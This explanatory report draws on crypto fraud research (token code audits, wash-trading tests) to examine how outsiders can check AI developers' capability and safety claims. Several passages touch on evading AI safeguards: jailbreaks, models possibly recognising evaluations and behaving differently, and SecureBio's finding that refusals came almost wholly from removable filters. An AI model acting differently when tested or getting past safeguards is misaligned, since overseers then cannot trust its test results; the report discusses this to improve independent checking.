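# Lessons from the crypto boom for checking AI developers' claims

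## The crypto boom and the claims AI developers make

Cryptocurrency is digital money whose ownership records are kept on a network of computers rather than at a bank. Between 2017 and 2022, cryptocurrency businesses took in tens of billions of dollars from the public, largely by claiming that a program would enforce the seller's promises, that a coin would hold its price, or that a company still had its customers' money. Many of these claims were false. Courts, regulators and academic researchers have since worked out how, often in great detail, and their findings show which kinds of checking caught false claims and which missed them.

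Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now also make claims that outsiders struggle to check. When a developer announces that a model can break into well-defended computers, or that it will refuse to help with a weapon, most readers have only the developer's account. People disagree about how closely the AI industry resembles crypto, but borrowing crypto's checks requires a narrower similarity. In both fields, the party making the claim also holds most of the evidence.

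### Ledgers, tokens and exchanges

A blockchain is a list of who owns what, copied onto many computers that keep their copies matching. If Ana wants to send Ben one bitcoin, she sends a message to the network, and every computer updates its copy to show that Ben owns the coin. No bank holds a master copy. Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues point out in *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (2019), a law-review study of crypto fundraising, that the coin itself never moves. It is an entry in the list, and owning it means holding the private key, in effect a password, that lets the owner change the entry.

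A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. Cohney and colleagues imagine a soda company with a good recipe but no money and no vending machines. It sells "Colacoins" instead of shares and promises that its future machines will accept only Colacoins. A buyer owns no part of the company and has no claim on its profits. The buyer is betting that the machines will exist and that people will want to use them.

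A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that moves tokens by fixed rules. The soda company could write one that locks up the founders' Colacoins for two years, so that they cannot sell them in the first month and disappear. Despite the name, a smart contract need not be a legal contract, and it enforces only the rules in its code.

A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed price, usually one US dollar. In the most common kind, a company takes a dollar for every token it issues, keeps the money in bank deposits or government debt, and promises to buy tokens back at a dollar each. Other designs hold little or nothing in reserve and rely on trading incentives to keep the price fixed.

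An exchange is a company that lets people swap ordinary money for tokens. A customer links a bank account, deposits $500 and sees $500 of bitcoin on a screen. Usually the exchange keeps the private keys, so the customer has only the company's promise to hand over the bitcoin. Bitcoin's inventor wanted to remove the trusted middleman, but most people who bought bitcoin through an exchange still relied on one.

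### From the token sales of 2017 to the failure of FTX

The boom began with token sales like Colacoin's, which promoters called initial coin offerings. Cohney and colleagues, using figures from a tracking site, count 453 of them in 2017, which raised an estimated $6.58 billion. Another 684 raised $17.47 billion in the first half of 2018, nearly three quarters of the total, though people usually remember 2017. For comparison, Facebook's stock-market debut in 2012 raised $16 billion. No Wall Street investment bank backed these token sales, so nobody did the vetting a bank does before a share offering. By late 2018 the projects were worth a fraction of their earlier prices, many had still not delivered a working product, and analysts were talking of a "crypto winter".

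Prices recovered, and in November 2021 one bitcoin cost almost $69,000 and all cryptocurrencies together were worth about $3 trillion. In May 2022, the Terra project's stablecoin fell below its intended price of one dollar and was nearly worthless within days. Several crypto lenders failed that summer, and in November the exchange FTX went bankrupt, unable to return its customers' deposits. Bitcoin ended the year below $17,000.

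A number of crypto companies and schemes collapsed, but Bitcoin's ledger kept adding entries throughout, and the big reserve-backed stablecoins survived and grew. *Mapping Stablecoin Supply* (Ahmed and Bhattacharya, 2026) put the total supply of dollar stablecoins at $300 billion in August 2026, flat since October 2025. Reserve-backed coins made up about $270 billion of that, nearly all of it in Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC.

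How people use these coins is harder to establish than how many exist. Ahmed and Bhattacharya find about $76 billion of them on exchanges, which suggests that trading other tokens is still a prominent use. Half of the supply sits at addresses they could not link to any venue. The same coin can also have quite different uses on different blockchains. Exchanges hold about 70 percent of the USDT on the Ethereum blockchain but under 5 percent of the USDT on the Tron blockchain. So it is true that stablecoins are widely used in 2026, but much of that use has not been measured.

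Bitcoin stood at $59,818 on December 2, 2026, according to Hostetler (2026) in *Current price of Bitcoin for December 2, 2026*. Three days later it was below $41,000, about half its price a month earlier, as Inquisitr reported in *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). The US National Security Agency had urged a faster move to new encryption because of advances in AI. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026) that the price recovered to $44,600 after OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some internet cryptography and said that the public faced no immediate threat.

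With roughly 20 million coins in existence, that price still values Bitcoin at around $900 billion, and there is no public evidence that anyone has broken its cryptography. In 2022 the worry was about the companies around the ledger, but now it is about the mathematics that proves who owns an entry in the ledger itself. Geoffrey Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered estimates that about 2 million bitcoins are in wallets whose public keys are already exposed, and a method for working out private keys from public ones would put those coins at risk. At least some traders seem to have bought back in because they trusted what two AI developers said about systems that neither had named.

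### What AI developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what the public knows about these models comes from what the developers publish.

The most familiar claim is the benchmark score, which rates an AI model on a fixed set of tasks so that it can be ranked against other models. Developers also cite demonstrations, which are single feats. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November announcement of its newest models, reports that the model settled two unsolved questions about black holes, produced original designs for three electronic devices that worked, and took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. A demonstration shows that the model did something at least once. Customers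 would also need to know how many attempts failed and how much humans helped to judge what to expect in ordinary use.

A system card is a long document that reports a developer's test results and safeguards for a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), false statements, the deception of users, and tests by outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

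Like a legal brief, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues from numbered claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Of the four supporting claims, two are that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining all four. That is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are independent, but they may not be. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. If they do, that could make both the tests of current models and the good record of earlier ones misleading.

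This report covers two kinds of claims, which need different evidence. A capability claim is a claim that a system can do something. A safety claim is a claim that a system will not cause some harm, or that a safeguard works. One properly witnessed success is enough to show that a model can formalize a proof, but no number of harmless answers can show that it will never give a harmful one.

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses every one. If the true failure rate were *p*, and each request were an independent draw, the chance of a clean run would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. So the clean run rules out, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above roughly 3 in 1,000. Over a million such requests, that still leaves room for some 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that real attackers will send the same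 sort of request as the tester did, when in fact they try to find a different sort. Anthropic writes in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, and the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly it searched.

In practice the two sorts of claim are hard to separate. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This capability claim works as both an advertisement and a warning, since OpenAI's own rules then require stronger safeguards, and each safeguard needs its own safety claim. A seller of Colacoins had no comparable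 reason to announce that the product was dangerous.

Some safety claims rest on the model lacking a capability. In the same system card, Anthropic judged that its model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held that judgment "with some uncertainty". Tests can miss a capability if the tester does not get the best performance out of the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic's verdict on the next version, which was the same, but criticizes how Anthropic reached it. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed the line, without making clear what result would have counted as crossing it.

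In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say they do not think developers could settle such doubts by publishing more. Some of the relevant details are rightly confidential, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Readers of a public document also usually can't tell whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues conclude that outsiders are right to be wary of companies "checking their own homework", and that independent experts need access to the private material.

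### Three questions to ask of a claim

Checking a claim, in crypto or in AI, comes down to three questions:

1. Does the system do what its maker says it does?
2. Does it do so by the means that its maker describes?
3. Does the answer matter to the person who uses it?

A product can deliver the result its developer claims without working the way the developer says it does. In an invented example, a small firm sells a program that translates contracts from Portuguese into English, and says the translation is done by its own model, trained on legal texts. A customer submits fifty contracts and has a bilingual lawyer check the translations. Forty-nine are good, so the firm's claim about the result holds.

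But the firm has no model of its own. Its program forwards each contract to a much larger company's AI and returns the reply. The lawyer could check five hundred more translations without learning this, because the translations are good. To find out, somebody would have to look at something other than the output, such as the program's network traffic or the firm's bills.

Whether it matters depends on what a person wanted from the firm. A customer who wants readable English at the advertised price has lost nothing so far, but one with confidential contracts has been sending them to a company it never agreed to deal with. Everyone who relies on the service will have a problem if the larger company raises its prices or cuts the firm off. An investor who thought the firm owned a legal translation model has instead invested in a script that forwards text to the larger company.

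Real tests can reveal the same gap between a result and how it was produced, even when no one is being deceptive. The biosecurity group SecureBio found such a gap when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release, as described in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI protects such a model in two layers: it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filter programs monitor the traffic and block what gets through. On one set of dangerous biology requests, every version with the full safeguards refused every time, so anyone testing the finished product would have found nothing wrong. SecureBio also tested a version with the filters off, and an early variant of it rarely refused, which showed that the filters had accounted for nearly all the refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without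 the filters.

An ordinary user of the finished product would never have noticed the difference. It would have mattered to everyone else once somebody got around the filters, because the product had very little other protection.

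## Token sales and OpenAI's o3 checked against what was delivered

Buyers in the token sales of 2017 could check the seller's claims about how a token worked. Each project published a sales document, usually called a white paper, and put the token's program on a public blockchain, where anyone with the skill could read it. Cohney and colleagues checked whether the code matched what the sellers had written for the 50 sales that raised the most money that year.

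### Promises in the white paper and in the code

The researchers picked promises that a program can enforce and that a sensible buyer would care about. One was a limit on supply. If the soda company sells a million Colacoins and then makes nine million more for itself, its customers' share falls from all the coins to a tenth of them. Token buyers had little to rely on against this except the program, whereas shareholders have some legal protection because a company's founding documents cap the number of shares and its directors owe duties to the owners.

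Sellers also promised lock-ups on insiders' tokens, like the one on the Colacoin founders. Blackmoon Crypto, for example, said that a fifth of its tokens would go to its team and advisers through a smart contract that would release them over 24 months, with none released in the first six. Matchpool showed why buyers might want lock-ups. Within days of its sale, which reportedly raised $5.7 million, one founder quit and wrote that the chief executive had withdrawn 37,500 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, without explanation.

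Finally, the researchers checked whether the seller could change the program after the sale. They don't regard this power as bad in itself, since any project that lasts will eventually need to change its rules. But buyers ought to know about it, because a company that can rewrite Colacoin can decide that the coin no longer buys fizzy drinks.

To check a supply limit, a reader finds every part of the program that creates tokens, then sees who can run it and whether it stops at the promised number. To check a lock-up, the reader looks for a rule that blocks transfers of the founders' tokens before a certain date. Ethereum runs machine code that people can barely read, so the researchers worked from the readable version. Many developers upload theirs to a website called Etherscan, which translates it into machine code and checks that the result matches the program on the blockchain, so a reviewer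 can be sure of reading the code behind the token that customers buy. The researchers got some of their code from GitHub, where programmers keep work in progress, and nothing guarantees that a copy there matches the program on the blockchain.

The researchers could read the code of 45 of the 50 projects. Forty of those had promised a limited supply, and 29 of the 40 had written the limit into the program. Thirty-six projects had promised a lock-up, but 25 of them had no code for it. The makers of 12 tokens had kept the power to alter them, and only four of the 12 had told buyers.

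Cohney and colleagues also looked at promises to destroy surplus tokens, and they gave each project a "distance" score from zero, where paper and code agree, to four. There were 11 failures on supply, 25 on lock-ups and 8 on disclosure, for a total of 44, or a little under one per project. The failures were spread across many projects, since the missing lock-ups alone put at least half of the 50 above zero.

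Even where a promised lock-up was missing, the founders may have signed employment contracts that tied up their tokens, or they may have kept their word. But buyers lost the guarantee, and without it founders could easily revise the promise. One project, NaPoleonX, replaced its six-month lock-up with a four-stage release halfway through its sale.

### Whether anyone read the code

Cohney and colleagues compared the returns on tokens with coded and uncoded lock-ups and found no detectable difference. One might expect a difference if buyers cared about lock-ups and checked for them. Cohney and colleagues conclude that no one reads smart contracts.

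The returns are weaker evidence for that than they look. The comparison is between 11 projects and 25, and token prices were swinging wildly at the time, so only a huge difference would have been detectable. Returns could also be equal if buyers read carefully and paid less for the riskier tokens at the start, since they would then have had no reason to earn less later.

The reaction in July 2018 to the hack of a popular token is better evidence. Until then, people in the industry had hardly discussed whether sellers could alter tokens. Although the code had always been public, several well-known figures noticed only after the hack that the makers of some widely traded tokens could replace the program or freeze all transfers, and they were angry about it.

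Some buyers may have relied on a specialist to read the code for them, and the Paragon token shows how that could go wrong. Its code had a reviewer's certificate, but it also contained a rule for charging fees that would eventually have exhausted the supply if the token had stayed in use. A reviewer looking for ways to steal tokens can pass a program that works as written but is badly designed, and a buyer who sees the certificate may not ask what the reviewer checked. Paragon settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in November 2018, but the case was about selling unregistered securities and did not address the fee rule.

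The study has limits. The sellers behind the 50 biggest sales of 2017 may have been more careful than the other 400 or so, or just better at marketing. The researchers could see what a program did but not what founders had agreed to in private. They also tested only promises that could be written into code, so a seller could pass every test and still never build the promised product.

### The o3 announcement

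Nobody outside OpenAI can examine the internals of its models the way Cohney and colleagues examined a token's code. The nearest equivalent is to run the released model on the same test the developer used and compare the scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with OpenAI's o3 model.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced Epoch's benchmark of hundreds of new, unpublished mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Most models solved around 2 percent of them. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2 percent. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* expresses shock at the score and reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, was shocked too when asked about it the next day.

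Also on December 20, the public learned that OpenAI had helped pay for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, and many hadn't known that an AI company was funding the work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* added that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding. It had asked before launching the benchmark in November but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

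A developer that has the answers could train its model on them, and the model would score well by remembering them. Less blatantly, it could choose training material that resembles the problems. The usual defense is a held-out set of test problems that the developer has never seen. Epoch said it was finalizing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. This is weaker than a true held-out set, because a company with the questions can hire mathematicians to answer them. The set was also still unfinished when Epoch described it, after OpenAI had announced its score. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one commenter wanted OpenAI to state in writing how it had used the problems, since breaking a binding commitment would carry more legal risk than breaking a "fuzzy verbal agreement".

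The o3 score available to the public in December 2024 came from OpenAI's own run, on problems OpenAI owned, before the model was for sale. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On April 18, Epoch published its own result for the released model, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* put at about 10 percent.

### Where the missing points went

At least three things had changed between the two scores: the model, the amount of computation behind each answer, and the set of problems.

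OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December version, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, had tested the December version, which it calls o3-preview. That version handled only text, while the released o3 could also take in images. In BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI employee Wenda Zhou explains that the company tuned the released model for speed and real-world use. This is an ordinary business decision, since most customers would rather have a good answer quickly than wait much longer for a slightly better one.

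Computation matters because models like o3 do better when they can work longer on a problem. On one of ARC Prize's tests, o3-preview scored 76 percent under a computation limit and 88 percent without it. All the released versions of o3 used less computation than the one ARC Prize had tested. OpenAI may also have used a better scaffold, the software around a model that runs its calculations, feeds back the results and lets it try again. Such choices can change a score. A smaller model, o3-mini, got 20 percent on FrontierMath with eight tries per problem and 32 percent when it could use the programming language Python.

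The problems had changed as well. Epoch AI notes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI's figure may come from an early set of 180 problems, whereas its own comes from a later set of 290. If the added problems were harder, the same model would score a lower percentage on the later set.

The change in the test doesn't seem to explain the whole drop in o3's score. A score of 25.2 percent on 180 problems is about 45 solved, and 10 percent of 290 is about 29. Adding problems to a test can lower the percentage a model solves, but not the number. Epoch had taken ten problems out of the private set to publish as examples. Even if o3 had solved all ten in December, 35 would remain, provided that the other early problems were still in the later set. The released o3 therefore seems to have solved fewer problems on a longer test. Some of that could be luck because the numbers are small, but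 most of the gap probably comes from differences in the model and the computation. Separating those two would require running the December model under Epoch's conditions, and OpenAI never put that model on sale.

The December score was a poor guide to the product. Someone who bought access to o3 in April expecting it to solve one in four FrontierMath problems got a model that solved closer to one in ten. OpenAI's December figure was for a model that existed, but the company later sold a different model under the same name.

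The gap does not show that OpenAI invented the first score. ARC Prize had run o3-preview on its own puzzles and confirmed that the results were the best to date, so the December model was strong. The gap also does not show that OpenAI trained on the answers. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since OpenAI had access to most of the problems in Epoch's April test, and a model that had memorized the solutions should have scored well above 10 percent.

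A later test gives more direct evidence on this. Epoch added 50 much harder problems, known as Tier 4, and made two of them public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI could see 28 of the other 48, with solutions, while Epoch held out the remaining 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in two runs. If inside knowledge had helped, the model should have solved a larger share of the 28 than of the 20. Instead, it solved three of the 28 (11 percent) and five of the 20 (25 percent).

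Eight problems is a small sample. Even if access made no difference, five or more of the eight would come from the held-out set about 18 percent of the time, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 Pro was better at problems OpenAI had never seen. GPT-5 Pro is also a different model from o3. The result is still useful because it answers a question that outsiders could only argue about in December 2024.

### FrontierMath in late 2026

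The dispute over 25 and 10 percent now looks small. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports that it solved 40 of 41 private Tier 4 problems, or 97.6 percent. The same table lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8 percent. By September 12, AI models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Unlike many of the token projects, OpenAI delivered to customers the mathematical ability it advertised in December 2024, and released models have since gone far beyond it.

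OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems, but that can't explain a score this high, because a model that misses one problem in 41 has also solved nearly all of the held-out ones.

Between o3 and Astra, Epoch AI found errors in the test itself. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later Epoch released a second version, which corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42 percent of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In one of the public examples, several models had been giving the right answer to a question that Epoch had misstated. If mistakes like that were common, the older scores were probably too low, including both of o3's. The comparison between o3's two scores is more reliable than either score alone, because the errors would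 have lowered both.

Mathematicians have moved on to testing AI models on unsolved problems, which have no answer key to leak. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026 and had five AI models try to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent, and the other four models solved none.

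Adamczewski and Bloom wanted fixed conditions because companies' announcements of solved problems usually lack them. When companies leave out the failures, readers have "a numerator without a denominator". A fixed list of problems supplies the denominator. Two announced proofs are still proofs, but a score of two out of 68 also shows how many problems went unsolved.

### Which version to test

Token buyers and o3's customers could both have followed the rule of testing the version that is sold. This is fairly simple for a token, because the program sits at one address on the blockchain and Etherscan can confirm that the readable source code matches it. It is harder for an AI product, which has more parts, several of which can change its test score.

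ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness (another word for scaffold), in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. It scored 99.9 percent, and cost less to run, with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI put the higher figure in its announcement, with a footnote about the settings.

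Here the stricter-looking test may have understated what the product can do. A customer who builds on OpenAI's system can use those features, so 99.9 percent may be closer to what that customer gets. The standard harness is instead for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both figures, which seems like the right solution. Labeling o3's two scores the same way would have left much less to argue about.

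Paying for more computation can have a similar effect. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave several systems ten problems with unpublished solutions. Astra alone solved seven for $36. An academic team's harness built on the same model solved nine for $1,888. A headline saying that Astra solved nine of ten would be defensible, but it would mislead readers who could spend only $36.

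Even a product's name is not enough to identify it. OpenAI says in footnotes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the GPT-5.6 Sol it sells to programmers. It also says that it ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, and that results may differ a little from those in ChatGPT. Its tables show each model's best score at any effort setting, though many people will use a cheaper one. On ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent at the highest setting and 17.5 percent at "low".

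Some developers' results come from models that aren't for sale. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from October 2026, presents new theorems proved by an internal model. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on which model found it, so verifying these results doesn't require testing the released version. But they don't show what the models available to subscribers can do.

For dangerous abilities, the rule can give the wrong answer. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking skills with the production safeguards switched off. It scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The version OpenAI sells refuses to write such attacks, so a security firm that bought it because of that score would be disappointed. But anyone deciding how well OpenAI must guard the model needs the score without safeguards, because a thief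 or a successful jailbreaker would get something close to that version. A claim that the safeguards work should still be tested on the product as sold, with the safeguards on.

The hardest part of checking an AI developer's claims is that the product keeps changing. Only 12 of the 50 tokens could be altered after the sale, but a company that runs its model on its own computers can alter it at any time. It can swap the model, rewrite the standing instructions or adjust the filters, and the customer may notice only slightly different answers. A test result therefore applies to a particular version on a particular date. To be useful later, it has to come with the exact version, the effort setting, the harness and the cost, and the developer has to announce when any of these change. Epoch gives each revision of its own benchmark a number and a dated note. In November 2025, for example, it noted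 that models could now use ten times as much text per problem, and it reran a selection of recent models after that change.

When a model changes, somebody has to test it again, and each retest makes the held-out set a little less useful. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, Epoch has to send the questions there, so only the solutions stay fully private. For data security, Epoch ran one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, through a separate hosting company, which was possible only because DeepSeek lets others run its model. For a model that only its developer can run, a tester needs either enforceable terms on what the developer may keep or a steady supply of new problems.

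Customers can do a small version of this by keeping a private collection of their own tasks, with a fair number in it, and running it after each update. If a model gets about seven in eight tasks right and a firm tests it on 200 fresh tasks each time, the score will move by five points or more about one time in eight even when nothing has changed.

The check used for tokens can be applied to AI with changes. Testers should run the released version for claims about what customers get, and the version without safeguards for claims about danger. Either result stops being valid when the developer changes the model. Etherscan's step has no ready equivalent in AI, because a customer who sends a question to an AI company usually can't confirm which model answered it.

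## Faked trading volume and inflated AI leaderboard scores

Anyone with access to a released AI model can check a benchmark score by running the benchmark again, but outsiders can't repeat a cryptocurrency exchange's past trading to check its reported volume. Exchanges announced their trading volumes, ranking websites copied the figures, and newspapers quoted the websites. In 2019, two groups of researchers concluded from the exchanges' own published trades that most of the reported volume was probably fake.

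AI models are ranked too, and a developer can raise its model's ranking without improving the model. Only some of the methods that exposed fake trading help detect this.

### Why exchanges traded with themselves

Suppose Ana offers one bitcoin for sale at $8,000 and buys it herself from a second account. She still has the bitcoin and the money, less any fee, but the exchange's public record shows an $8,000 trade. This is a wash trade, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes as a transaction that creates artificial market activity without changing who really owns anything. If Ana repeats it a thousand times in a day, she adds $8 million to the reported trading volume. An exchange that does the same on its own platform pays any fees to itself.

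Busy exchanges attract customers because people can trade there quickly without moving the price much. In 2019 the most widely cited ranking website, CoinMarketCap, ordered exchanges almost exactly by reported volume, and many exchanges got much of their web traffic from it. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021 draft) estimates that an exchange that faked 70 percent of its volume moved up 46 places, although another passage of the draft puts the gain at "more than 25".

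Some exchanges got their customers to fake trading volume. Fcoin rewarded users with its own tokens for trading, which gave them a reason to trade with themselves. Cong and colleagues also cite the Canadian exchange Coinsquare, which admitted in a 2020 settlement to about 840,000 wash trades involving around 590,000 bitcoins.

### Bitwise and its ten real exchanges

The best-known early estimate of faked trading volume is Bitwise's *Presentation to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2019). Bitwise, an asset manager, had a commercial interest in the findings because it wanted permission to list a bitcoin fund on a stock exchange. The SEC had refused an earlier fund because it feared manipulation. Bitwise argued that exchanges with fake volume had damaged bitcoin's reputation, and that the real market was small and orderly. It said these exchanges often faked volume to win the fee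 for listing a new token, which ranged from $1 million to $3 million in 2018.

Its staff wrote software that read prices and trades off the screens of 81 exchanges four times a second. One of them, CoinBene, claimed $480 million of bitcoin trading a day, about 18 times as much as the American exchange Coinbase. But its trades arrived in pairs, a purchase and a sale of roughly the same size. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price was $34.74, against one cent at Coinbase. Competition among traders in a market that busy should have narrowed the gap. CoinBene also had about 10,000 Twitter followers, compared with a million for Coinbase.

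Bitwise checked whether trade sizes looked natural, whether volume jumped at the same hours as on other exchanges, and whether the gap between buying and selling prices behaved as it would in a busy market. One exchange, CHAOEX, reported about the same volume every hour for nearly three days, with no drop overnight. Bitwise concluded that only ten exchanges of any size had real volume. Together they traded $273 million of the reported $6 billion a day, so about 95 percent of the reported volume was fake or served no economic purpose.

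The SEC rejected the fund later that year. It found that Bitwise had not shown that it had identified the real market, or that the real market was isolated from the fake one. The SEC also said that Bitwise's own figure of 95 percent fake trading undermined its claim that bitcoin is inherently resistant to manipulation.

Bitwise had judged its charts largely by eye, without formal statistical tests. It declared the trading volume of the exchange BitForex fabricated even though BitForex had passed one of the three checks. Some in the industry also criticized Bitwise's numbers, including Alameda Research, a trading firm affiliated with FTX.

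### First digits, round numbers and large trades

The published version of *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports formal tests on 448 million trades in four major coins on 29 exchanges between July and early November 2019. Three of the exchanges, Bitstamp, Coinbase and Gemini, held a New York State license, and the researchers used them as the honest comparison. They divided the other 26 by web traffic into ten better-known and 16 lesser-known exchanges.

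One test looks only at the leading digit of each trade, which is 4 for a trade of 0.43 bitcoin. Suppose a trader's orders grow along with her savings. To go from 1 bitcoin to 2 they have to double, but to go from 9 to 10 they need to grow by only 11 percent. She will therefore spend much longer placing orders that begin with 1 than orders that begin with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share of each leading digit *d*:

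P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, the digits 1 to 9 should appear as the first digit of 30.1, 17.6, 12.5, 9.7, 7.9, 6.7, 5.8, 5.1 and 4.6 percent of trade sizes, respectively. At Coinbase, 32.75 percent of bitcoin trades began with 1. All three licensed exchanges passed the test, while two of the ten better-known unlicensed exchanges and half of the lesser-known ones failed for at least one coin.

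Whether an exchange passed depends partly on how the researchers set up the test. In a standard significance test on millions of trades, the difference between 32.75 and 30.1 percent would be overwhelming evidence against Coinbase. The researchers knew this and sensibly tested the percentages instead of the raw counts.

The digit test also misses a lot of fake volume. An exchange that reported every genuine trade twice would double its reported volume without changing the proportion of trades starting with each digit. A forger who knows Benford's law can also make up trade sizes that follow it.

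Another test relies on people's preference for round numbers. Someone who wants about a fiftieth of a bitcoin will usually buy 0.02 rather than 0.0193. Among Bitstamp's trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin, 16.4 percent were for exactly 0.02, and no unrounded size accounted for more than 2.6 percent. A program that generates fake trades of random size doesn't produce these peaks at round numbers. On half of the lesser-known exchanges, Cong and colleagues found no peaks for any coin. The test can miss fraud, because a forger could program the peaks in. It can also flag honest trading, because many legitimate traders use programs that don't favor round numbers.

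The researchers also looked at the largest tenth of trades. In many financial markets, the chance that a trade exceeds a size *x* is proportional to *x*^−α, with α between 1 and 2. If α is 1.5, trades above 20 bitcoins are about 35 percent as common as trades above 10. In the draft, Cong and colleagues report that the licensed exchanges fitted this pattern for every coin, as did half of the better-known unlicensed exchanges, but three quarters of the lesser-known ones did not. The test could miss small fake trades, since they barely affect the largest tenth.

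The researchers also used round numbers to estimate how much volume was fake. In a simplified version, suppose honest exchanges have 70 unrounded trades for every 30 round ones. If another exchange reports 30 round trades and 270 unrounded ones, 200 of its 300 trades are surplus and count as fake. The actual calculation used volumes and a regression, and the estimated fake share on unlicensed exchanges averaged 77.5 percent. As a check, they used two of the three licensed exchanges to predict the third, and the method labeled less than 5 percent of the volume as fake on average.

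The 77.5 percent estimate depends on the assumption that honest traders behave alike on every exchange. If unlicensed exchanges attracted more legitimate trading programs, the method counted some of those programs' trades as fake. When Cong and colleagues adjusted for differences such as an exchange's age and web traffic, the estimate fell to about 61 percent. Even the 16.3 percent estimated from first digits alone, which they regard as a lower bound, is a lot of fake trading.

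The two investigations also disagree about particular exchanges. Bitwise listed Binance as the largest of its ten real exchanges, with $110 million in daily volume. Cong and colleagues estimated that, on average, more than half the volume was fake at a group of three exchanges that included Binance. Bitfinex, another of Bitwise's ten, failed the digit test for two coins. So it was reasonable for the SEC to doubt that Bitwise had found the real market.

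### Checking the tests against leaked records

Proving a wash trade requires knowing who was on each side, so an unusual pattern is not enough. This became possible for Mt. Gox, an exchange that collapsed in 2014, when hackers leaked its internal records. In *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, Aloosh and Li (2023) searched those records for trades in which the same account was both buyer and seller.

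Researchers found 115,275 wash trades on Mt. Gox between June 2011 and May 2013, or 2.1 percent of the total. On some days, wash trades made up as much as 60 percent of the volume. The real figure is probably higher, since Mt. Gox let one person open many accounts. But Mt. Gox had few competitors for most of that period, so it had less reason to inflate its volume than the exchanges of 2019 did.

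Aloosh and Li then ran the indirect tests on trades they already knew to be wash trades or not. The first-digit test worked well, as the wash trades clearly broke Benford's law and the other trades did not. The round-number test was less reliable. With the 2019 definition of a round size, neither group showed any peaks, and Aloosh and Li warn that the test needs a careful choice of what counts as round. The test of large trades tended to give the wrong result.

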